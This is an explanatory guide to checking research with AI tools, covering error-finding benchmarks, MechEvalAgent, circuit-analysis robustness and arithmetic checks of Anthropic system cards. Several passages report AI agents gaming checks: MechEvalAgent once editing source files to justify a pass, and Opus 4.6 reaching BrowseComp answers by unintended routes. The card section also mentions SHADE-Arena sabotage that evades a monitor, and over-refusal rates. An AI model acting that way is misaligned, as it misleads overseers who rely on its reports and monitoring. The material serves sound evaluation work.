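GPT-5 typically returned nine passages. A reader who checked all nine would probably still miss the planted error, although some of those passages may have contained real mistakes.

Xi and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. After a model planted errors, they discarded any that the same model could find or rated as too easy. Only 7% of the errors GPT-5 generated remained. Recall depends on the errors as well as the checker, so neither the 39.1% nor Bianchi and colleagues' 60% is an estimate of recall on natural errors.

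The share of errors a model finds also depends on its instructions. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and asked two older open-weight models to review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when told to cross-check the abstract, tables and figures.

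The models found fewer errors when given the figures as well as the text. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway. Newer models may handle figures better, but mismatches between figures and text were among the most common problems in *PRISMM-Bench*, so a person should compare the figures with the text.

### Twelve systems compared

The most detailed comparison so far comes from Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, who tested twelve systems on 15 machine-learning papers and 15 astrophysics papers. All 30 papers were newer than the models' training data. Eleven of the systems reviewed both sets, and the twelfth, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, reviewed only the astrophysics papers. For each paper, there was an unchanged copy and three copies with planted errors, 357 errors in all. The errors came in four types:

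- numbers, such as an abstract that differs from the main text in the second decimal place
- mathematics, such as a flipped sign
- citations, such as a claim that reverses what the cited paper found
- general issues, from typos to contradictions between the abstract and the main text

The table shows the percentage of planted errors that eight of the systems found in the machine-learning papers. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the long prompt had nearly 6,000 words of instructions. Claude Code is an agent that can run code, and Skepthical is Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, which combines models from three companies.

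| System | Numbers | Mathematics | Citations | General | All | False flags on unchanged copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 80.0 | 77.8 | 28.9 | 68.9 | 63.9 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 91.1 | 91.1 | 57.8 | 84.4 | 81.1 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 55.6 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 43.9 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 84.4 | 77.8 | 57.8 | 68.9 | 72.2 | 11.5 |
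| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 57.8 | 62.2 | 26.7 | 57.8 | 51.1 | 22.7 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 86.7 | 71.1 | 60.0 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 6.8 |
| Skepthical | 91.1 | 77.8 | 53.3 | 84.4 | 76.7 | 4.0 |

There were only 45 errors of each type, so small differences mean little. For example, the overall difference between GPT-5.5 with the long prompt and Skepthical is not statistically significant. The larger differences are informative. With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 found nearly six times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two small models that other researchers had trained to review papers found less than 3% of the errors.

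The long prompt helped all three models on these papers, but most of the benefit came from telling them what to look for. A 471-word prompt that named the four types of error, with brief examples, raised GPT-5.5 from 63.9% to 76.1%. On the astrophysics papers, this shorter prompt also produced many more false flags, between 17% and 27% of the total for the three models.

The best systems found about nine in ten numerical errors, including many that GRIM or statcheck could not have tested. Skepthical has a good way of combining a language model with fixed rules. Two models from different companies each list numerical statements worth checking, with an exact quotation for each. Skepthical keeps only the statements on which both lists agree, and a third model rereads each quotation to confirm the number. Ordinary code then does the arithmetic, such as adding up a table column. When this part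 of the system missed an error, it was usually because the models had not selected the relevant statement.

Different systems also miss different errors. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 80.0% of the numerical errors and Claude Code found 91.1%, and the errors they found overlapped barely more than they would by chance. If their misses are independent, the two together would find about 98%. A checker who uses both must also sort through two sets of false flags.

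### False flags on unchanged papers

The last column of the table is the share of a system's flags on the unchanged copies that were clearly false. These copies can contain real mistakes, so a flag on one isn't automatically wrong. On the 15 machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt raised 69 flags, of which 9 were false (0.6 per paper). Skepthical raised 99, of which 4 were false (about 0.3 per paper).

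Both figures are lower than the 0.9 for Bianchi and colleagues' checker, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Zubeldia and colleagues did not count ambiguous flags as false, and they used language models and automated checks as judges. For general issues, the judging models agreed with each other only moderately, and nobody compared the verdicts on false flags with a human's. For one paper, a human checked the verdicts on planted errors and agreed with 127 of 132. In the other five, the models credited a system with finding an error that the human thought it had missed.

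Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. On the machine-learning papers, 67% of the stronger systems' flags about mathematics were judged false, compared with 3% of their flags about general issues.

This is hard to reconcile with Bianchi and colleagues' results. If 54% of their 316 flags concerned mathematics, as in the full sample, about 171 flags were mathematical. Even if all 53 false flags were among them, at least 69% of the mathematical flags would have been real. The two studies used different systems, papers and judges. Bianchi and colleagues used people as judges, while Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module. Until someone has people judge both sets, a checker should be especially careful with objections to a formula or proof.

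### Checkers in use at conferences

Conferences are already offering such tools to authors. Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into sections, uses more computing power on the difficult ones, and merges the resulting reports. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions to ICML and to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)* (Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) announced that authors submitting to NeurIPS 2026 could use it too, and ICLR has since made it available for its 2027 conference.

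Jayaram and colleagues also tested the tool on 29 natural errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. All 29 errors had led to a correction or retraction. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) with a single request, and the full tool found 26 (89.7%).

This is better evidence than a test with planted errors, but the sample is small, and it contains only errors that someone had already noticed. The models' training data may also have included discussions of the retracted papers. Jayaram and colleagues do not report how many false positives the tool produced in this test.

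In a survey of authors who used the tool at STOC and ICML, over 90% of respondents found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML considered it mostly or entirely factual. Authors know their own papers well enough to dismiss a mistaken objection quickly, but an outsider would need longer.

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further and gave every submission to its main track a clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a cost of less than $1 per paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. These preferences don't show how many errors the AI reviews caught.

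Running a cheap tool many times is not a good substitute for using a better one. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. After ten runs, a reader would have about 100 possible problems to check. If the runs are independent, there is still a 35% chance that the critical one would not be among them.

### A small example

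Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, propose a common format for reporting the results of AI tests. In the version of 9 June 2026, two numbers in the abstract differ from those in the introduction:

| | Abstract | Introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 10 | 12 |
| Test results covered | 101,843 | 101,955 |

A fixed rule could not check these numbers by recomputing them, because no formula connects them. To check them, a language model only has to recognise that both passages describe the same interviews and the same collection of results.

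The rest of the paper suggests that 12 is the right number of interviews. A later section also has 12, and the interviewees' labels go up to P5 and T7, which fits five people in one group and seven in the other. One sentence lists ten of these labels, but it names only the interviewees who raised a particular point. The abstract has the lower number in both discrepancies, so Reuel and colleagues may have written it before adding the last interviews and results. A later version may correct the abstract.

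The two totals differ by 112 results, or 0.1%, which is too few to noticeably change the paper's conclusions about how much information published test results leave out.

### A procedure for checking a document

A checker can get most of the benefit of these systems with an ordinary language model and some care:

1. **Ask for errors, not a review.** Name the types to look for, such as totals that don't add up, or an abstract that disagrees with a table. If the document's source files are available, use them instead of the PDF to avoid conversion errors.
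2. **Ask for a ranked list with locations.** Each flag should include the page, an exact quotation of every passage involved, and the calculation or reasoning behind it. Ranking lets a checker with little time start with the most serious flags.
3. **Look up the quotations.** If a quoted passage isn't in the document, reject the flag. If it is, read the text around it for a definition, footnote or change of denominator that would explain the apparent error.
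4. **Recompute the result by hand or with code.** A second model's agreement is not enough, because it may make the same mistake. For a mathematical flag, check the paper's own notation first and then look for a counterexample or work through the disputed step.
5. **Log every flag, including the rejected ones.** Record the model, its version, the prompt and the date, and then the verdict on each flag and the reason for it.

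The rejected flags are worth keeping because they show how precise the model was on this kind of document, so the next person to use the same model and prompt knows roughly what to expect. Recording why each flag was rejected also saves others from investigating the same false alarm again.

The log doesn't include the errors the model missed. To estimate roughly how many there are, the checker can plant about ten errors in a copy of the document, run the same prompt on it and count how many the model finds. If the model misses half of them, a short list of flags on the original is weak evidence that the original has few errors.

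## Rerunning the analysis and varying its settings

The checks described so far need only the document. A checker who also has the code and data can rerun the analysis and then vary its settings. Reviewers often lack the time even to rerun it, so researchers have begun to automate that step.

### An agent that reruns experiments

*The Story is Not the Science* describes MechEvalAgent, a system released in February 2026 that evaluates interpretability research by running its code. It uses the coding agent Claude Code and needs each project's plan, report, code and data, along with a walkthrough of the code. Published papers rarely come with a plan, so for those the developers extracted the goal, claims and methods from the paper.

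Separate agents then work through yes/no checklists in three areas. For coherence, they check whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, whether the effects are large enough to matter, and whether the report justifies its choices and includes some measure of uncertainty. If an AI agent did the research, they also check whether it did the task it was given.

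To test reproducibility, one agent checks whether each block of code runs and computes what it should. Another repeats the experiment from the plan and code without seeing the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. A third compares the new results with the originals and accepts differences of up to 5%.

To test generalisability, an agent looks for a new model and new data on which the finding still holds. If the paper proposes a new method, the agent also looks for a similar task on which it works. The test is lenient because the agent has up to three tries to find a suitable model or dataset, and one working example is enough to pass.

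The developers tested the system on 30 research outputs. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate a known finding. In another ten, an agent had investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories from human researchers.

Over 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. Human experts using the same checklists found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 that the experts had not reported. MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes to check a project done by agents and about an hour to check one done by humans, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per project.

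The most common consistency failure was a missing significance test or other measure of uncertainty, which affected 80% of the outputs. All 20 of the agents' projects failed this check, but only four of the ten human projects did.

### What rerunning can reveal

In one project, an AI agent looked for the circuit that a language model uses to complete acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". Its report gave a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well the circuit worked. When MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment, it got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, but the report did not mention this. MechEvalAgent had followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. The human expert had found nothing wrong with this project.

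The difference between the two values isn't alarming, because a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.85 if each example contributes one pair of values. The problem is that a reader would have assumed the figure came from the full dataset, and nothing in the report indicated otherwise.

Having the code helped in other cases too. A human-written project on removing concepts from language models reported results for probes and adversarial attacks, but its repository had no code for either. In another project, the human expert criticised an AI agent for switching to a different model without justification. MechEvalAgent read the code and found that it switched models only if the first one failed to load.

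Some problems could be found without running any code. One agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit had retained −4.2% of the full model's performance, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong answer. The experts also caught some errors that MechEvalAgent missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, an agent reported a value of +0.13 as if it covered the whole task, when it came from a single translation task.

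### How far to trust MechEvalAgent's results

The figure of over 90% is the share of projects that failed at least one of up to 11 checks, not the share whose results failed to reproduce. Two of the checks concern redundant or irrelevant code. If a project had a 20% chance of failing each of 11 independent checks, it would have a 91% chance of failing at least one. The redundancy check was also unreliable, since MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed on it only 30–40% of the time.

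The rule for combining runs also raises the failure rate. The developers ran every evaluation three times and counted a pass only if all three runs passed. If a single run wrongly fails a check 10% of the time, at least one of three independent runs will do so 27% of the time. The developers had some reason to be strict, because the agent tended to grade ambiguous cases leniently and in early tests sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass. But a majority vote seems to work better, since it raised agreement with the experts from just over 80% to 89.4%.

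The checklists call for roughly 600 verdicts across the 30 projects. If the experts' 87 failures are failed checklist items, a program that passed everything would have agreed with the experts about 86% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore less informative than the share of those failures that MechEvalAgent found, which was 67 of 87, or 77%.

Agreement fell to about 45% when the developers removed the code or the ability to run it. This drop is weaker evidence for the value of running code than it seems, because the restricted versions still had to judge matters such as whether the results replicated, and they tended to answer "fail" when they could not tell. Answering "pass" every time would have given much higher agreement.

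There is also the question of who judged the results. The three experts were all authors of the paper, and only one of them assessed each project, so nobody knows how often two experts would have disagreed. The same experts rated MechEvalAgent's assessments, giving average scores above 4.7 out of 5, but no outsider has confirmed the 51 extra failures. (The paper's appendix gives an average of 4.57 extra failures per project, which would be 137 in total instead of 51. The two figures may count different runs.)

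MechEvalAgent is useful for finding specific problems that a person can then confirm. The 30 projects provide little evidence of how often published interpretability papers fail to reproduce, because AI agents produced 20 of them and the developers chose the other ten.

### One task under thousands of settings

An analysis can reproduce perfectly and still depend on a choice that another competent researcher would have made differently. Mahale, whose tables held up well under the arithmetic checks described earlier, set out to measure how much such choices matter by asking whether two analysts with the same model, task and software would describe the model's circuit in the same way.

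Mahale used GPT-2 Small and had it complete sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Every setting came from a published implementation, so that each was defensible. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers contributed most and how widely the contributions were spread. The statement's format follows the EU's documentation requirements for high-risk AI systems. To guard against bias, Mahale fixed the plan and the thresholds before the main run and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

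Two specifications chosen at random from the 7,561 that produced a statement had a 73.2% chance of disagreeing, as the earlier recalculation confirmed. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of these specifications, was that the circuit was widely distributed and mainly in the early layers. The second most common, produced by 28.5%, was that it was sparse and mainly in the late layers.

Agreeing on one setting in advance would not have solved the problem:

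| Setting held fixed | Pairs that still disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Circuit-finding method | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of altered input | 70.9% |
| Prompt style | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Circuit size mattered more than any of these settings. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, so it is not surprising that their descriptions disagreed. Mahale therefore removed size from the statement, leaving only the layers, and compared only circuits with the same number of edges. The disagreement fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold set in advance.

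That 27.1% averages two very different groups. The 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges never disagreed with others of the same size. Among smaller circuits, the printed counts imply that about 45% of same-size pairs disagreed. Circuit size also explains much of the conflict between early and late layers. Almost all of the largest circuits must belong to the early-layer group, while about two thirds of the smaller ones point to late layers. An analyst who preferred small circuits would therefore usually reach a different conclusion from one who preferred large ones.

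The search did find something real about the model, however, though not enough to show where the behaviour comes from. At a fixed size, statements based on randomly drawn edges disagreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 27.5% for statements based on the discovered circuits (using the version of the statement that includes size).

### What limits this result

The single-author study covers one model and one task. Mahale planned to replicate it on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026. Disagreement might be higher or lower with a larger model.

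The discarded specifications counted earlier were spread so unevenly across the four metrics that one metric supplied 52% of the results instead of the intended 25%.

The 73.2% is also not the probability that two real analysts would disagree. It gives equal weight to every combination of settings that produced a circuit, whereas real analysts often use the same popular defaults and would probably agree more often. However, the software left out some defensible methods that researchers use.

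The rule that produces the statements involves choices, such as how many components make a circuit "sparse". Mahale tried nine other ways of dividing circuits by size, and the disagreement stayed between 70% and 77%. The cut-offs alone are therefore unlikely to have produced the main result.

### Changing the data

Even with fixed settings, a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. Méloux and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three language tasks. They used *bootstrap resampling* to make 100 new datasets, drawing prompts at random from the original so that some appeared more than once and others not at all. They then searched for a circuit with each dataset.

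The average Jaccard similarity between the resulting circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that similarity share about 72% of their edges. The similarity was higher with newly generated datasets of the same kind (0.790) and with paraphrased prompts (0.799).

(They also report a circuit error of 0.440 for the bootstrap circuits and only 0.150 for the paraphrased prompts. This comparison is unfair because they did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks, subject–verb agreement. In the one model for which the main text breaks down the errors by task, that task had the highest errors.)

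Changing the settings had a larger effect. In one Llama model, two methods for finding the circuit that compares years produced circuits with a similarity of just 0.086. The circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so that score means they shared three. A few edges can change the score a lot when circuits are this small, but sharing only three is still a poor result for two methods that are supposed to find the same circuit.

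Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small and found that it varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. Estimates from the faster approximations that most researchers use varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

Larger datasets and better approximations could reduce some of this noise. They would not help if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, because even unlimited data could not identify a single correct one. The study measured the total instability and could not separate these two causes.

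Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average similarity of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their own average, 0.561, is well below that. A checker with limited computing time could start by resampling the prompts, then change the metric and the circuit size, since these mattered most in Mahale's study. The checker should record both the list of edges and whether the paper's conclusion changes, because a few different edges may not affect the conclusion.

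### Different circuits, same computation?

The two circuits for comparing years that shared only three edges both gave different answers from the full model on some inputs, one on 20% of them and the other on 19%. The circuits may each have captured part of the same process, in which case disagreement between circuits would be much less worrying.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give the best evidence for this possibility. They studied a simple copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". They grouped the words by frequency in the models' training data, and added a control group of mixed frequencies. They ran three searches for each of the five groups in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

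Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words and were larger. But edges found only with one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activations between groups and found them interchangeable. Without these tests, a researcher might have concluded that the models process rare words in their own way.

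To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models on a task with two rules that used different parts of the network, and the tests detected the difference. In the copying task, the tests could still have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, or differences inside individual components.

When testing a circuit, some researchers keep every outgoing edge from the selected components instead of only the edges that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so papers need to state which version they tested.

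Mahale answers the objection by measuring whether the circuits in that study succeed and fail on the same prompts, as they should if they all carried out the same computation. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, compared with about 59.7% expected by chance. Corrected for chance, the agreement is only 0.015 out of 1.

This reply is good but not decisive. The smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, so their successes may have been mostly luck, whatever their mechanism. The largest were right 95% of the time, and their few errors are little evidence of how they handled the other prompts. Mahale does not report swapping activations between circuits or testing whether edges from one circuit help another, which would better test whether the circuits work in the same way.

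Both studies may be right, since they used different models, tasks and search methods. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words, while Mahale varied the analysis. Even if all of Mahale's circuits did the same computation, a published claim that the late layers do most of the computation would still depend on the analyst's settings.

### Two explanations of the same kind of network

A result depends on which patterns researchers look for and what they count as an explanation, as well as on the settings. A dispute over how small networks learn *group operations* shows how much these choices can matter.

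A group is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the 120. Two teams trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the result of combining two operations, then tried to work out how the networks did it.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the networks multiply matrices. Every rearrangement can be written as a matrix (a grid of numbers) so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the two rearrangements combined. On this account, a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and picks the answer that best matches the product.

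Four kinds of evidence supported the theory. The network's output scores followed the predicted pattern, and its input and output weights looked like tables of the right matrices. The product of the two matrices could be extracted from the hidden layer. Removing the parts essential to the theory ruined the network's performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every neuron has nearly the same input value across whole sets of rearrangements, called *cosets*, such as all those that put a given object in a given place. On this account, each neuron helps to rule out one set, and together the neurons leave only one possible answer. The 25 combinations of object and place are enough to identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

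Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. For example, counting shared cosets would produce the same pattern in the output scores as multiplying matrices. They could not replicate the rest, and found no sign of matrix multiplication except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

They also tested their account by altering the networks. As they had predicted, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues ran the same tests on a network that could not be using cosets in the proposed way, and the results went in the same direction. Passing the tests was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account.

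Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. They identified a structure in which the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors, and this structure accounts for both teams' observations.

Wu and colleagues then put the explanations to a harder test, on the grounds that researchers who understand a network should be able to prove it is accurate without trying every input. They turned the coset account and their own into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and ran them on 100 networks. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the networks, while their own guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input.

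It also guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and Wu and colleagues accept that they understand only about half. They found that many of the others lacked the structure they had proposed. A failed guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, though, because the program may assume that the parts the explanation leaves open behave worse than they do.

Mathematicians have since proved that some of what the teams observed holds in simplified networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that each neuron almost always settles on a single *irreducible representation*, one of the basic families of matrices from which all the others can be built. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that networks learn these families one at a time if their weights start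 close to zero. Both results support the idea that irreducible representations matter, which neither team disputed, but they do not show that the networks in the original dispute multiply matrices.

The teams disagreed mainly because they looked for different patterns, and much of the evidence could not distinguish between their explanations. Lan and colleagues cite this dispute in calling for auditing standards and blame it on inconsistent methods, which is not quite right because Stander and colleagues had deliberately copied the original setup.

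Arithmetic would not have settled the matter either. Chughtai and colleagues report that two independent patterns have correlations of 0.509 and 0.767 with the network's output scores and together explain 84.8% of the variance. The squares of the two correlations add up to 0.847, which matches within rounding. The numbers are consistent, but they fit both explanations, so checking the arithmetic cannot show whether the result depends on one analyst's choices.

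## Checking the numbers in system cards

Outsiders can rarely rerun the tests in a system card, because the developer keeps the model's weights, most of the transcripts and many of the test questions private. Readers can still check the document itself, and the corrections developers have published are a good guide to what can go wrong.

### What Anthropic has corrected

Anthropic puts a changelog near the front of many of its cards. Leaving aside ordinary typos, the corrections include:

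| Kind of error | Card | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Opus 4.6 | Four scores on three benchmarks fell by 0.1 to 0.24 percentage points |
| Training data | Opus 4.5 | The model had trained on more of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles than the card stated |
| Test settings | Opus 4.8 | A "1M token limit" was really an unlimited budget |
| Test settings | Fable 5 | The best result on one benchmark came at "high" effort, not "max" |
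| Quotation | Mythos Preview | Words attributed to Mythos Preview came from Opus 4.6 |
| Outside findings | Mythos Preview | The account of another organisation's findings did not match the latest version of its report |
| Figure labels | Fable 5 | Figures in three sections had "Mythos" where they should have had "Fable" |

Wrong settings and labels can matter as much as wrong scores. Anthropic corrected the token limit six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card. Until then, anyone trying to reproduce the result with a limit of one million tokens might have got a lower score and wrongly concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated its score. Anthropic fixed the Fable 5 labels after two days. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so a reader could have taken results for the protected version as results for the unprotected one.

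The correction about training data is more serious. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Anthropic had written that it trained Opus 4.5 only on the public training puzzles, when it had actually used a mixture of the public training and public test puzzles. The original chart also showed scores on the public test set, which could be inflated if the model had already seen some of those puzzles. Anthropic replaced them with scores from a semi-private set that the model had not trained on. (The changelog adds that "all reported numbers" came from the semi-private set, which can't be true of the original chart.)

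Recalculating the scores would not have exposed the wrong statement about training data or the misattributed quotation. Anthropic removed the quotation from the Mythos Preview card a day after publication, but only someone with access to the transcripts could have known which model wrote it.

Some corrections change a safety claim without changing any number. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the Mythos Preview card, discusses the system that monitors the model for bad behaviour. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that its red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, had covered only one key component of that system. The corrected claim is much weaker, because an attacker might get past a part that nobody tested.

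A correction can also be incomplete. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic committed to writing sabotage risk reports for future frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities. The Opus 4.6 card first described the commitment as covering "all future models" exceeding those capabilities. Anthropic then added the word "frontier" to match the original, but left out "clearly", so the corrected sentence still makes the commitment sound broader than it was. Readers can find this error by comparing the two public cards.

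### Why counting corrections is misleading

The Opus 4.6 changelog has eight entries and the Opus 4.8 changelog has one, but this is poor evidence that the later card was more accurate. Several of the Opus 4.6 corrections exist only because Anthropic improved its method of detecting cheating and rechecked old results. Without that recheck, the Opus 4.6 changelog would be shorter and the card would be less accurate.

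Ranking companies by their published corrections would also penalise the ones that look for errors and disclose them. A company that never rechecks its results, or edits its cards silently, would have a perfect record. Lists of corrections are hard to find for OpenAI's and Google's cards, although OpenAI did explain its revision of the GPT-6 Astra card.

Readers should also save a copy of any card they rely on. The versions of the Opus 4.6 card are at separate web addresses, so anyone with the addresses can compare them. For the Mythos Preview card, the best evidence of one apparent change comes from two unofficial sources. The summary *Section 6* gives Opus 4.6's score on a mathematics olympiad as 42.3%, while the wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview* gives it as 66.2% and mentions a revision of the card on 14 April 2026.

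If Anthropic did change this score, the revision was about a hundred times as large as the BrowseComp corrections described below. It would also change the card's comparison with Mythos Preview, whose score of 97.6% is 2.3 times the lower figure but only about 1.5 times the higher one.

### The BrowseComp corrections

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. According to Anthropic, it has 1,266 questions. In March 2026 the company found that Opus 4.6 had reached some of its correct answers in unintended ways, and lowered two scores. GRIM, which tests whether a whole number of correct answers could produce a printed percentage, works well here:

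| Setup | Original score | Correct answers | Corrected score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 83.97% | 1,063 | 83.73% | 1,060 |
| Several agents | 86.81% | 1,099 | 86.57% | 1,096 |

With 1,266 questions, a reported score of 83.97% means between 1,062.997 and 1,063.124 correct answers, and the only whole number between those is 1,063. The other three scores also fit exactly one whole number each. This check is fairly strict, because only about one in eight two-decimal percentages can occur with 1,266 questions.

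The counts also match Anthropic's explanation. For the single agent, Anthropic found three more unintended solutions and marked them wrong, which lowers its count from 1,063 to 1,060. For the team of agents, Anthropic found 11, blocked the leaked material and ran those questions again. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, so the team's count fell by three, from 1,099 to 1,096.

This supports Anthropic's account of the correction, but not the corrected scores. The original scores would have passed the same GRIM test, because answers reached in unintended ways had been counted as correct. GRIM cannot detect any such answers that are still counted.

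The explanation also shows that Anthropic treated the two setups differently. It gave the team a second chance at its disputed questions but automatically marked all three of the single agent's disputed answers wrong. If the single agent had also kept credit for about eight in 11 of its disputed answers, it would have regained about two, or 0.16 percentage points. The team would still be ahead, because the gap between the setups is 2.8 points. Anthropic also rechecked only the best single-agent result, so the lower points on its chart of performance against computing budget may still include unintended solutions.

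A similar correction to another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, is harder to verify because Anthropic printed only one decimal. It found three more cases of cheating and lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. With 2,500 questions, the original score means 1,327 or 1,328 correct answers, and the new one means 1,324, 1,325 or 1,326. A loss of three fits, but so would a loss of one, two or four. (The wiki page on Mythos Preview still lists 53.1% for Opus 4.6 in a table based on the April card, so the correction may not have reached Anthropic's later documents.)

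GRIM is useless for many of the card's other scores. On a test of reading scientific charts, for example, Anthropic averaged five runs of 1,000 questions each. With 5,000 answers, every percentage with one decimal place is possible.

### Other checks of the Opus 4.6 card

Most of the arithmetic in the card's basic safety tables is correct. Anthropic reports how often four models gave harmless responses to harmful requests and how often they refused harmless requests. It breaks down each of these eight overall rates by two modes of operation and by seven languages. All eight match, within rounding, both the average of the two modes and the average of the seven languages.

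The text about these tables is less accurate. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.6 refused slightly fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.5, and that this trend was "consistent across all tested languages". But refusals fell in only six of the seven languages. In English, they rose from 0.22% to 0.37%. The sentence is true only if "this trend" refers to the passage's other comparison, that Opus 4.6 refused more often than two other models did. Both English rates are low, but a reader who skipped the table would not learn that over-refusal rose in English.

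A second mismatch concerns DeepSearchQA, another search benchmark. Anthropic reports 92.5% for a team of agents and 91.3% for the best single agent, and gives the difference as 1.4 percentage points. The reported scores differ by 1.2 points, and the unrounded scores could differ by at most 1.3. The error remained after four rounds of corrections, though it doesn't affect which setup did better.

Anthropic's results on WebArena, a test of using websites, call for a less obvious check. The company ran each task five times and reported *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For Opus 4.6 the results are:

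| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at least once | 68.0% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73.4% | 74.0% |

The usual way to calculate pass@2 from five runs is to average over every possible pair of runs, and likewise for the other values. If Anthropic did this, a checker can work backwards to find how many tasks the model solved in exactly none, one, two, three, four or five runs. For example, 26.0% of tasks were never solved. The share solved exactly three times is ten times the following sum, where each number is a percentage of tasks *not* solved:

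28.3 − 3 × 27.5 + 3 × 26.6 − 26.0 = −0.4

So the model would have solved −4% of the tasks exactly three times, which is impossible. Rounding could bring this up to zero only if it had shifted all four percentages by the maximum amount, each in the direction that lowers the result. Anthropic more likely calculated some of the values another way, such as by counting only the first *k* runs. The same calculation for Opus 4.5 gives −1%, which rounding can easily explain. Before calling the −4% an error, a checker should ask Anthropic which formula it used.

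The card's reasoning about sabotage also needs careful reading. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. With extended thinking, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time, significantly more often than earlier models. Without it, the success rate was 16%. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that the risk has not increased, because the model did not improve in "the higher performing out of the two main settings".

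Opus 4.6 did improve in the setting where it performs better. Anthropic presumably means that Opus 4.5 succeeded 26% of the time without extended thinking, which is higher than either score for Opus 4.6. The argument is reasonable, but readers have to reconstruct it.

### Two charts about honesty

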